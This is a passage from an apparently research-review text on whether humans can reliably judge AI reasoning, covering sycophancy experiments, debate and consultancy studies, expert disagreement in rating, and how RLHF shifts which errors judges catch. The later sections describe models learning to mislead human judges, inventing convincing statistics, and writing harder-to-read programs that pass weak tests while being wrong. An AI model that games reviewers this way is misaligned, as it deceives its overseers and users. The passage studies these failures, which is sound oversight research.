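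The ratings without arguments came from different people in an earlier study, so some of the changes may reflect differences between the two groups. Giving a wrong option a higher rating can also be reasonable. Someone who had not considered that a dropped glass might land on a trampoline has reason to think a bounce more likely once an argument mentions it. But the arguments reduced the gap between the ratings of right and wrong options, which people need when they have to choose between them.

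The number of words in an argument had almost no linear relationship with how much workers changed their ratings. Longer text alone is therefore unlikely to have swayed them, but GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, so this result provides little evidence about texts of very different lengths.

### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

People who rate answers for RLHF usually choose between two. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested such choices with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One reply agreed and argued convincingly for it, while the other explained why it was wrong. Five crowdworkers, who were told not to look anything up, said which reply was better.

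Across the 1,330 comparisons, workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human ratings, also usually scored the correction higher. In the hardest group, however, it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. When the correction was a bare sentence such as "I don't think that's right", the reward model scored the false reply higher 95% of the time across all groups.

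The test favoured the false replies, because the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. They did not select the corrections this way. The test therefore shows how people judge false replies optimised for approval, and they may find ordinary wrong answers less appealing.

Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that a few of the 266 misconceptions may be true. Because they set the difficulty groups by ranking each misconception by the probability that Claude 2 gave to its being true, any true ones would tend to end up in the hardest groups. Those groups include the claims that recording lectures reduces attendance and that learning a language improves critical thinking. Both are at least arguable, so some workers who rejected a correction there may have had good reason.

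A newer paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), finds a weak general preference for agreement. It uses an AI grader to score how far each reply in three collections of human ratings agreed with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the reply that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

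| Collection and judges | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This matches the results from Anthropic's crowdworkers, but in Chatbot Arena the margin is largest for invalid moral claims, among the categories they list. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, whereas Sharma and colleagues' workers judged replies to other people's. People may find it harder to reject an argument that flatters their own view, although the datasets also differ in their topics and models. The scores measure agreement, so they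 don't show how often people prefer a persuasive argument for something false.

### Judging one small claim at a time

In 2020 the research organisation Ought tested whether judges who each saw only one step of an argument, and so could not be swayed by the rest, could together evaluate claims about film reviews. An expert read a full review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim with a tree of subclaims, each supported by short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

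Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

This rule makes it harder for false claims to pass but also rejects many true ones. Suppose judges pass a sound step 90% of the time and an unsound one 50% of the time. If their verdicts on different steps are independent, a true claim with four sound steps passes 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. A false claim with three sound steps and one unsound step passes 0.9³ × 0.5 ≈ 36% of the time. Longer arguments lower both figures.

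People who saw only the main claims did no better than chance. With the full trees, which had about four steps each, Ought accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, so 9% of the claims it accepted were false.

However, the researchers chose the passing mark after seeing the judgments. In this version, a step passed if, roughly speaking, its most sceptical judge gave it at least a 23% chance of being true. When they instead required the 25th percentile of the judgments to reach 50%, false trust rose to 40% and accuracy fell from 69% to 59%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. The results depended so much on the passing mark because different people gave very different probabilities for the same step.

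The researchers examined nine false claims that passed under the second rule. In eight, judges had overlooked missing evidence, which was also the kind of flaw that Park and colleagues' workers noticed least. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review made clear that the activists were older, but breaking up the argument had removed this context, which the judges needed. The opposing expert could reply only with short quotations, and no short quotation settled the matter.

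### Opposing arguments about a long story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) let judges see the whole case for each side in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. The material was mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for a correct or an incorrect answer, supported by one to three quotations. For each judge who chose the answer they had argued for, writers earned $0.10 if it was correct and $0.50 if it was incorrect.

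The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to consult the story and choose between two answers. Over three rounds, each worker alternated between seeing only the story, the story with both sides' quotations, and the story with the quotations and arguments. No worker judged the same question twice. The researchers had picked each wrong answer because it had fooled hurried readers, careful readers had called it the best of the wrong options, or both.

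| How the researchers picked the wrong answer | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasons | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. Judges were also about 1.2 points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument. Arguments for wrong answers were no longer than those for right ones, so this preference probably added random errors without favouring right or wrong answers.

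A slightly longer time limit would probably not have changed the result. With the arguments, judges typically finished in 57 seconds, and in a pilot, judges given 120 seconds did no better than those given 90. But even two minutes is too short to read the story. The writers also had not seen each other's arguments, so neither could point out what the other had left out.

#### Debates with replies

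Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used stories from the same collection in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, but let the two sides answer each other. Their 19 participants, all at New York University, took turns as debaters and judges. They included 12 members of the student debating team and six of the researchers. Debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so debaters could misinterpret the story but not invent lines from it. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop.

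For comparison, the researchers ran "consultancies", in which a judge questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The expert had twice the space per round, so the judge could read as much text as in a debate.

| Who argued | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

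The ten-point advantage with human experts is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the test treats every session as independent even though the same 19 people took part throughout. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 fooled judges much less often. Judges were right in 87% of the sessions where it defended a wrong answer and 74% of those where it defended the right one.

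Judges also stated how confident they were, and earned a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stopped at once and said 50% would score −1. After human debates the average was −0.89, but after human consultancies it was −1.24. With about four rounds per consultancy, the penalty for continuing explains at most 0.2 of that. So judges who were right 74% of the time still did slightly worse than if they had said 50% every time, because they were too confident when they were wrong. Someone who was right equally often and always said 74% would have scored about −0.83 before the penalty.

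#### Why one experiment found a benefit

The two experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Parrish and colleagues | Michael and colleagues, human debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Mechanical Turk workers | Mostly student debaters and researchers |
| Who argued | Freelance writers | The same group as the judges |
| Access to the story | Full text for 90 seconds | Quotations only |
| Exchange | One argument per side, with no replies | 2.7 rounds on average, with replies and questions |
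| Quotations | Genuine, with links to the story | Genuine, highlighted by the software |
| Compared with | The same quotations without arguments | One expert, wrong half the time |

Judges in both experiments could rely on the quotations, so quotation checks cannot explain the different results. Time, replies and skill may all have mattered. In the earlier experiment, both sides' quotations were what helped judges, but Michael and colleagues never tested whether their judges would have done equally well with those quotations and no arguments (last row of the table).

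The two results are consistent if an opponent helps mainly by giving someone a reason to show the judge the evidence for the right answer. Human consultants revealed more of the story than human debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), yet their judges were less accurate. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not used the evidence well. Judges made only about 25 mistakes in each format, so these percentages are rough.

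GPT-4's results also fit this explanation, because the model quoted less than half as much per round as human experts and often repeated itself. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used stronger and weaker language models as experts on hidden passages from the same collection. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that optimising those debaters for persuasiveness improved judges' performance. But when judges heard from a lone consultant, they agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate, according to Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) in *Confirmation bias*. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also attributes the advantage of debate on hidden passages to the evidence it brings out.

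### Debates between AI models without a hidden text

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Prolific workers with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged claims about the disease after reading AI arguments. Both groups judged the claims more accurately after debates than after consultancies, and the benefit was larger for those with mainstream views.

Carro and colleagues chose less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Through Prolific, they recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect general beliefs about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

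Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancies. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of debate, because the debate group started below 50%. If the debates had only made people guess at random, their accuracy would still have risen by about nine points. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, too few to rule out chance as the reason their final scores differ.

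Two other groups read a debate and then discussed it, one with other people and the other with two language models. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in the first group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the second, although neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is better evidence that debate helped. Judges were still wrong about four times in ten, far more often than after the human debates about stories. Carro and colleagues' judges could not question the debaters and had no source to check their claims against.

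When the researchers pooled the judges' verdicts by majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve judges' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

### Judges who expect the system to be right

In a consultancy, the expert is wrong half the time, so a judge gains nothing by deferring to the expert. Most people who check a real model's answers, however, have good reason to think it is usually right. Recchia and colleagues studied judges in this position, using questions on law, medicine and Lojban, the constructed language that also appears in *FindTheFlaws*. They told every participant that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it had answered 75% of the questions correctly.

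In the first study, 192 Prolific participants answered four questions each, talked to the AI for as long as they liked and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the AI's 75%. They reached the right answer on only 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had originally got wrong. In 20 of these cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant did not have to recognise that its argument was wrong. In 40 others, participants noticed the AI contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

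Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to accuracy overall (73% against 69%), but these participants were more accurate when the AI's original answer was wrong. Readers of the two-sided explanations of exam answers also tended to accept fewer wrong answers. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

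Some of the participants' deference to the AI was reasonable. By the end, they gave its original answer a probability of about 81%, not far above the 75% that its record alone would have justified. The study also can't isolate the effect of believing the AI was usually right, because everyone received the same description of it, with no comparison group who believed it was usually wrong or knew nothing about its record.

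People still judged answers unreliably when they had more time and better tools. In the second study, 106 freelancers each checked 48 of GPT-4's answers, spending about 20 minutes per question on online research. Half also had a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time. Accepting every answer would have been right 75% of the time. Research also made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

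Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from people giving their own answer when they already knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. That strategy works as long as people know things the model does not, but it doesn't require them to judge the model's arguments.

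## Crowds and experts judging the same material

The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study had time for research but did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Experts might have done better, but researchers have rarely shown experts and non-experts the same AI explanations. Much of the evidence comparing the two groups therefore comes from tasks that only resemble judging a model's reasoning, such as rating empathy or classifying political texts.

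### Legal experts and highlighted passages

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. They then used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to pick out the passages behind each prediction. MaRC looks for a small set of passages that preserves the prediction when kept and weakens it when removed. ISR scores words in several ways and keeps whichever scoring changes the classifier's output most.

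Two legal experts took part in the main test. Expert A read the facts of ten cases, knowing which article the Court had found to be violated in each, and marked the passages that supported this outcome. Expert B then read 30 documents, three per case, each containing only the passages from Expert A, MaRC or ISR, without the surrounding text. For each document, Expert B said whether the passages supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient to infer one.

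ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on". Expert A's passages were fewer and longer, often whole paragraphs, and Expert B found them far more sufficient.

The paper concludes that the models' reasons differ from the experts' "despite strong faithfulness scores". "Strong" is a fair description for MaRC, which scored 0.61 on sufficiency, compared with 0.25 for words chosen at random, but not for ISR, which scored only 0.28. The study also does not show that judging these passages takes legal training, because no lay readers took part and most people could see that a passage such as "agreement . 7 . on" explains nothing.

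Only Expert B judged the 30 documents, so agreement between experts on them can't be measured. During training, four experts judged single passages from five other cases. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for MaRC's passages and 0.53 for ISR's. The experts rejected more than 90% of the passages from each method, and at those rates both scores correspond to about 96% raw agreement. The researchers later dropped the single-passage question because the passages gave so little information about the outcome.

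Three AI judges agreed poorly with Expert B. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, and the highest value had a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.71. In one setup, two of the judges, Mixtral and Gemma, had a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, but each had a kappa of only about 0.2 with Expert B. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The thirty documents support only tentative conclusions because they come from ten cases and reflect one person's standards. If the ten cases were a random sample, seven failures in ten would fit a true failure rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, which is too wide a range to rank MaRC above ISR. The Court had found a violation in all ten cases, so predictions of "no violation" were not tested. Namazov and colleagues explain that the expert work cost thousands of euros, which ruled out a larger sample.

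### Empathy in conversations

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared crowdworkers with three communication experts on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The conversations came from four collections of 50, each with its own questions, for a total of 21 questions.

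Crowdworkers and experts showed one large gap in judging "interpretation", meaning whether a reply communicates an understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings. In one collection, crowdworkers saw strong interpretation in 50% of the conversations, and experts in 20%. The experts rated interpretation in one reply as weak, citing "Being alone is difficult". The crowdworker rated it as strong, citing "I reconnected with an old friend", which is about the person replying.

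This was also one of the questions on which experts agreed least. Weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, had a median of 0.29 between pairs of experts and was 0.37 between the crowdworker and the experts' median rating. The median of three ratings is steadier than one expert's rating, so the comparison slightly favors the crowdworker. Still, the gap between 50% and 20% may reflect different standards for "strong" more than an inability to tell better replies from worse ones.

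Across all 21 questions, the experts' advantage is clearer. Their median kappa with one another was 0.58, while the crowd's median kappa with them was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the median of the scores in its table is 0.33.) Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the questions. In 48% of the conversations where the experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding.

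Whether the crowd was wrong depends on what the ratings are for. On six questions, the people who had asked for support (the disclosers) also rated the replies they received. The crowd agreed with them more than the experts did (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd and the disclosers may both have been generous, out of politeness or a wish to look kind. But if the question is whether a reply "would make the discloser feel understood", the discloser's own answer is surely relevant, and the experts predicted it badly.

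### Classifying political texts

In a study by Nakamura and colleagues, 165 crowdworkers each classified 20 texts from one of 14 tasks. The researchers compared their answers with those of the three doctoral students who wrote the paper, not those of the people who had coded the texts for the original studies. Average alpha was 0.20 between crowdworkers and students, and 0.33 between language models and students. The models agreed with the students more than the crowdworkers did in 11 of the 14 studies.

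For two of the studies, on climate security and fiscal policy, five specialists with doctorates in political science also classified the same 20 texts. Ten language models mostly agreed on half of these texts ("clear" in the table) and were most divided on the other half ("contested").

| Who is compared | Agreement on clear texts | Agreement on contested texts |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
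| Two students | 93% | 60% |
| Two crowdworkers | 60% | 66% |
| A specialist and a student | 90% | 56% |
| A specialist and a crowdworker | 68% | 66% |

On the clear texts, crowdworkers did much worse than the students and the specialists. The students matched the specialists without any particular expertise in these topics, so specialist knowledge can't explain the gap. The students had a stake in the project and probably read more carefully than the crowdworkers, who were paid by the task.

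The specialists lost their advantage on the contested texts, where they agreed with one another no more often than the students did. They agreed slightly more often with crowdworkers than with the students, but with so few texts, this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Doctors and lay people given wrong advice

Medicine allows a more direct test because researchers can check a diagnosis. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues studied how lay people and doctors used an AI system that identified skin conditions. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives the numbers from the version *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. In one experiment, 623 lay people decided whether a picture showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care doctors and 320 medical students diagnosed four skin diseases. Some participants saw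 only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as a heatmap over the image or a paragraph written by a language model.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's university, reports that the written explanations helped lay people most when the AI was right, raising their accuracy by about 13%. But lay people also trusted these explanations when the AI was wrong. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A vague explanation gives a lay reader little to check, and someone who knows no dermatology may not notice that it would fit almost any mole.

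The doctors did best with the prediction alone. Xu and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion first. The MIT account also reports that wrong advice did not mislead the doctors, which is too strong given this finding. The Columbia account fits the evidence better, describing the effect as fading "sharply", though not completely, with clinical training.

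Even that comparison is uncertain, because the two groups did different tasks. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians listed possible diagnoses. Someone choosing between two answers can adopt the AI's choice, whereas a doctor listing diagnoses can include the AI's answer alongside others. Giving both groups the mole task would show how much of the difference comes from training.

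In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists all did the same task, and experience only partly protected them against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

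| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings with right suggestions | Correct readings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These drops may overstate the harm, because correct suggestions could have raised the figures in the first column. The radiologists saw only a suggested category, with no reasons, so the experiment shows that experts can defer to an unexplained suggestion but doesn't test how an explanation would affect them.

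*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested people who interpret X-rays, giving them an AI's verdict and a heatmap. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. The overall figure includes the students, so the qualified readers must have lost less than 4.8 points on average. When the AI was right, everyone gained about 13 points.

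*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews studies of clinicians and concludes that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight they give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. Experience does not reliably predict who benefits from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), explanations improved dermatologists' accuracy compared with predictions alone, but the gain had almost no correlation with experience (−0.08 among 61 dermatologists). However, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians gained most and experts did not benefit significantly.

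### Which kind of expertise helps

"Expert" can mean someone who knows the subject, someone trained in the rating task or someone who understands AI. A person can have one kind of expertise without the others, as when a dermatologist has never rated an explanation before.

There is good evidence that subject knowledge helps when the judgment depends on facts that most people lack. Radiologists with more experience resisted wrong suggestions better, and checking olympiad proofs required people with advanced training in mathematics. General education is a poor substitute, and it made no difference to how well people guessed which sentences a model relied on. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, crowdworkers with a degree agreed with the students about three percentage points more often than those without one. Crowdworkers who answered a political knowledge question correctly agreed with the students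 about two points more often than those who didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant when the researchers compared people working on the same task.

Training in the rating task mainly helps people apply a question consistently. Nakamura and colleagues gave 10 crowdworkers the original instructions for one task and 12 others a clearer version. Agreement among the workers (alpha) was 0.05 with the original instructions and 0.36 with the clearer ones. Their agreement with the students rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance. The clearer instructions led workers to interpret the question more alike, but not clearly in the same way as the students.

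The empathy study gives a rough idea of what brief training can do. Crowdworkers in one of its four collections had an hour of training, and their kappas with the experts were 0.70, 0.51 and 0.37 on that collection's three questions. The median on the other 18 questions was about 0.26. The trained workers also had simpler questions with only three possible answers, so training may not explain the higher agreement. It also did not close the gap with the experts. On whether a reply tried to explore the person's experiences, which should be easy to see, the trained workers' kappa of 0.51 was well below the experts' 0.74 to 0.84. The experts had little or no training in these particular questions, so their advantage must have come from existing knowledge or greater effort.

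The evidence is weakest that knowing about AI helps people judge its reasoning. People who were familiar with reasoning traces were no better at guessing how the sentences in them depended on one another. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports the most encouraging result, from three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warnings about the AI's errors reduced how much of its bias people picked up. Such a warning is a sentence or two about one particular system, so the result isn't evidence that a course on how language models work would help someone judge the models' arguments better.

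### Whether an expert's label can serve as the truth

Most of these comparisons treat the experts' answer as correct. That is reasonable only if experts largely agree with one another and would each give much the same answer on a different day.

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts in language technology and IT scored business proposals. When experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same. The rest had moved by one point, 37.5% up and 25% down. These percentages are exact eighths, so they could come from as few as eight scores, and a one-point change on a question such as market size is little cause for concern. But a model that reproduced the first set of scores perfectly would have matched only 37.5% of the second set.

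Disagreement between doctors is better documented. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. Pairs of physicians judging the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. Because 77% of all judgments were "met", chance alone would produce disagreement about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so alpha is roughly 0.38.

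Replacing the harshest physicians would barely reduce the variation in the labels, since differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of it. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% to individual cases, which includes both disagreement about the same answer and differences between answers that the physicians agreed about. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree, so disagreement accounts for about 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18, or 61%.

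Some of that disagreement looks avoidable. When a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Having physicians grade cases in their own specialty had no detectable effect either, but the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded, so they could easily have missed an effect.

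A panel can be much more dependable than any of its members. If one expert's ratings have reliability r, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the items, the average of k experts has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions on five scales, and a single expert's reliability was only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of them. The paper reports 0.79 to 0.84 for the experts' averaged ratings, but by the Spearman-Brown formula that would take about 15 experts. Each session had only 8 to 10, so 0.69 to 0.76 is a better estimate for a panel of nine. Such a panel is still much more reliable than one expert, but it would be an expensive way to label thousands of answers.

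Averaging works less well when experts want different things. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. Despite shared instructions and a calibrated scoring guide, their reliability ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage. Some of the gaps were consistent, with one psychiatrist scoring up to 1.69 points higher than another on a five-point scale.

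Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists scored responses differently because they had different priorities. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. This is harder to correct than one psychiatrist being more generous, where a researcher could subtract the difference. Three people can't show how common these views are among psychiatrists, and their explanations may be neater than the reasoning they used when scoring. But if one psychiatrist gives a response 5 for keeping a suicidal person talking, and another gives it 2 for not directing the person to emergency help, the average of 3.5 would suggest a mediocre response, which neither of them thought it was.

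## How training a model changes which errors judges catch

The crowdworkers and experts compared so far judged texts that did not change in response. In RLHF, developers use people's judgments to change what the model writes next. Judges who catch half of a model's mistakes before training may catch a much smaller share afterwards, even if they work just as carefully.

### Why a measured error rate goes out of date

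Suppose half of a model's answers are right, a quarter are wrong but persuasive, and a quarter are plainly wrong. A judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 80% of the persuasive wrong ones and 20% of the plainly wrong ones, so the false positive rate is 50%. The developer then trains the model to produce answers that this judge accepts. With the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model, the ideal result of training is

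new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. The table uses the judge's acceptance rate as the score, with β set to 0.2.

| Kind of answer | Judge accepts | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 50% | 76% |
| Wrong but persuasive | 80% | 25% | 23% |
| Plainly wrong | 20% | 25% | 1% |

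Training makes this model more accurate because the judge prefers right answers. It also removes nearly all the mistakes that the judge was good at catching, so the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers the judge accepts) rises from 50% to 77%. This change isn't visible in the judge's overall accuracy, which rises slightly, from 70% to 74%. False trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) falls from 36% to 21% because the model gives fewer wrong answers.

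The outcome is worse if the model lacks the ability or information to tell which answers are right. Training then can't increase the share of right answers, but it can still replace obvious mistakes with persuasive ones, so people approve more answers even though the model is no more accurate.

A similar problem arises in the theory of interactive proofs, where a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that a sound verifier must reliably reject false claims from every possible prover. An experiment with human judges usually measures how well they judge one model's reasoning at one stage of its training, so its results may not hold for the next version. The theory also assumes that the verifier carries out each check perfectly, but people make mistakes.

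### Readers and programmers before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how people's errors changed after a model was trained with RLHF. They distinguished three rewards: true correctness, which developers want but which is usually impractical to measure; the rating a person gives in limited time; and the score used in training, which a program calculates to imitate such ratings. A model that raises its training score without becoming more correct may have found a weakness in the scoring program, and people may share that weakness.

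For the reading task, the researchers used Llama 2, a small language model from 2023, and stories from the same collection as the debate experiments. The model chose between the correct answer to a question and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models, one fitted to earlier judges' verdicts on arguments about these stories and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena.

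For the programming task, another small model wrote solutions to competition problems. In a pilot, people had checked programs by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward matched human verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

The researchers hired 45 readers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After a practice phase they kept 35, removing people who were very inaccurate, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. Readers saw the story, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each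 program and could run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | False positive rate before and after | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judges' verdicts | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
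| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

After the models were trained, people approved more of their answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. With the Chatbot Arena reward, the model's accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Combined with the changes in approval and in wrong verdicts, this implies that the share of answers that were wrong but accepted rose by 9.3 points, while the share that were right and accepted rose by only 0.1 points. With the other reward used for the reading task, people's verdicts ended up less accurate than coin flips.

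The false positive rates come from about 100 wrong outputs per task, so each rise is uncertain by roughly 13 points either way. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible judges can't account for the results. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The students had relevant training, so the problem isn't limited to non-experts.

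#### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Before training, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot because its arguments switched from one answer to the other or used invented evidence unrelated to the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing. One question asked what would follow from redirecting money to open-access journals. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that publishers would have more funds. The earlier version argued in general terms, while the trained one produced figures such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. A reader agreed with the trained version, citing the "statistics in the article". The argument would have been weak even with genuine figures, because a gain to a national economy is little evidence of a rise in publishers' income.

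The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of the three to five tests a student tried. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated control flow. For one problem, the original model's program was wrong, but a student could find the mistake in a short, clearly named function. The trained model's program used nested loops instead, so students relied on tests, which it passed. It passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

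Wen and colleagues also trained both models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. The reading model's explanations remained unconvincing, since this training didn't reward persuasiveness, and readers often said they were unsure. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers more persuasive.

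### The dispute over the reading experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* described its method as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), after inspecting the code and rerunning part of the experiment. They found that the reward models received a question, two answers and an argument, but not the story the question was about. Without the story, a reward model has nothing to check the argument against, so it can reward little except how plausible the argument sounds.

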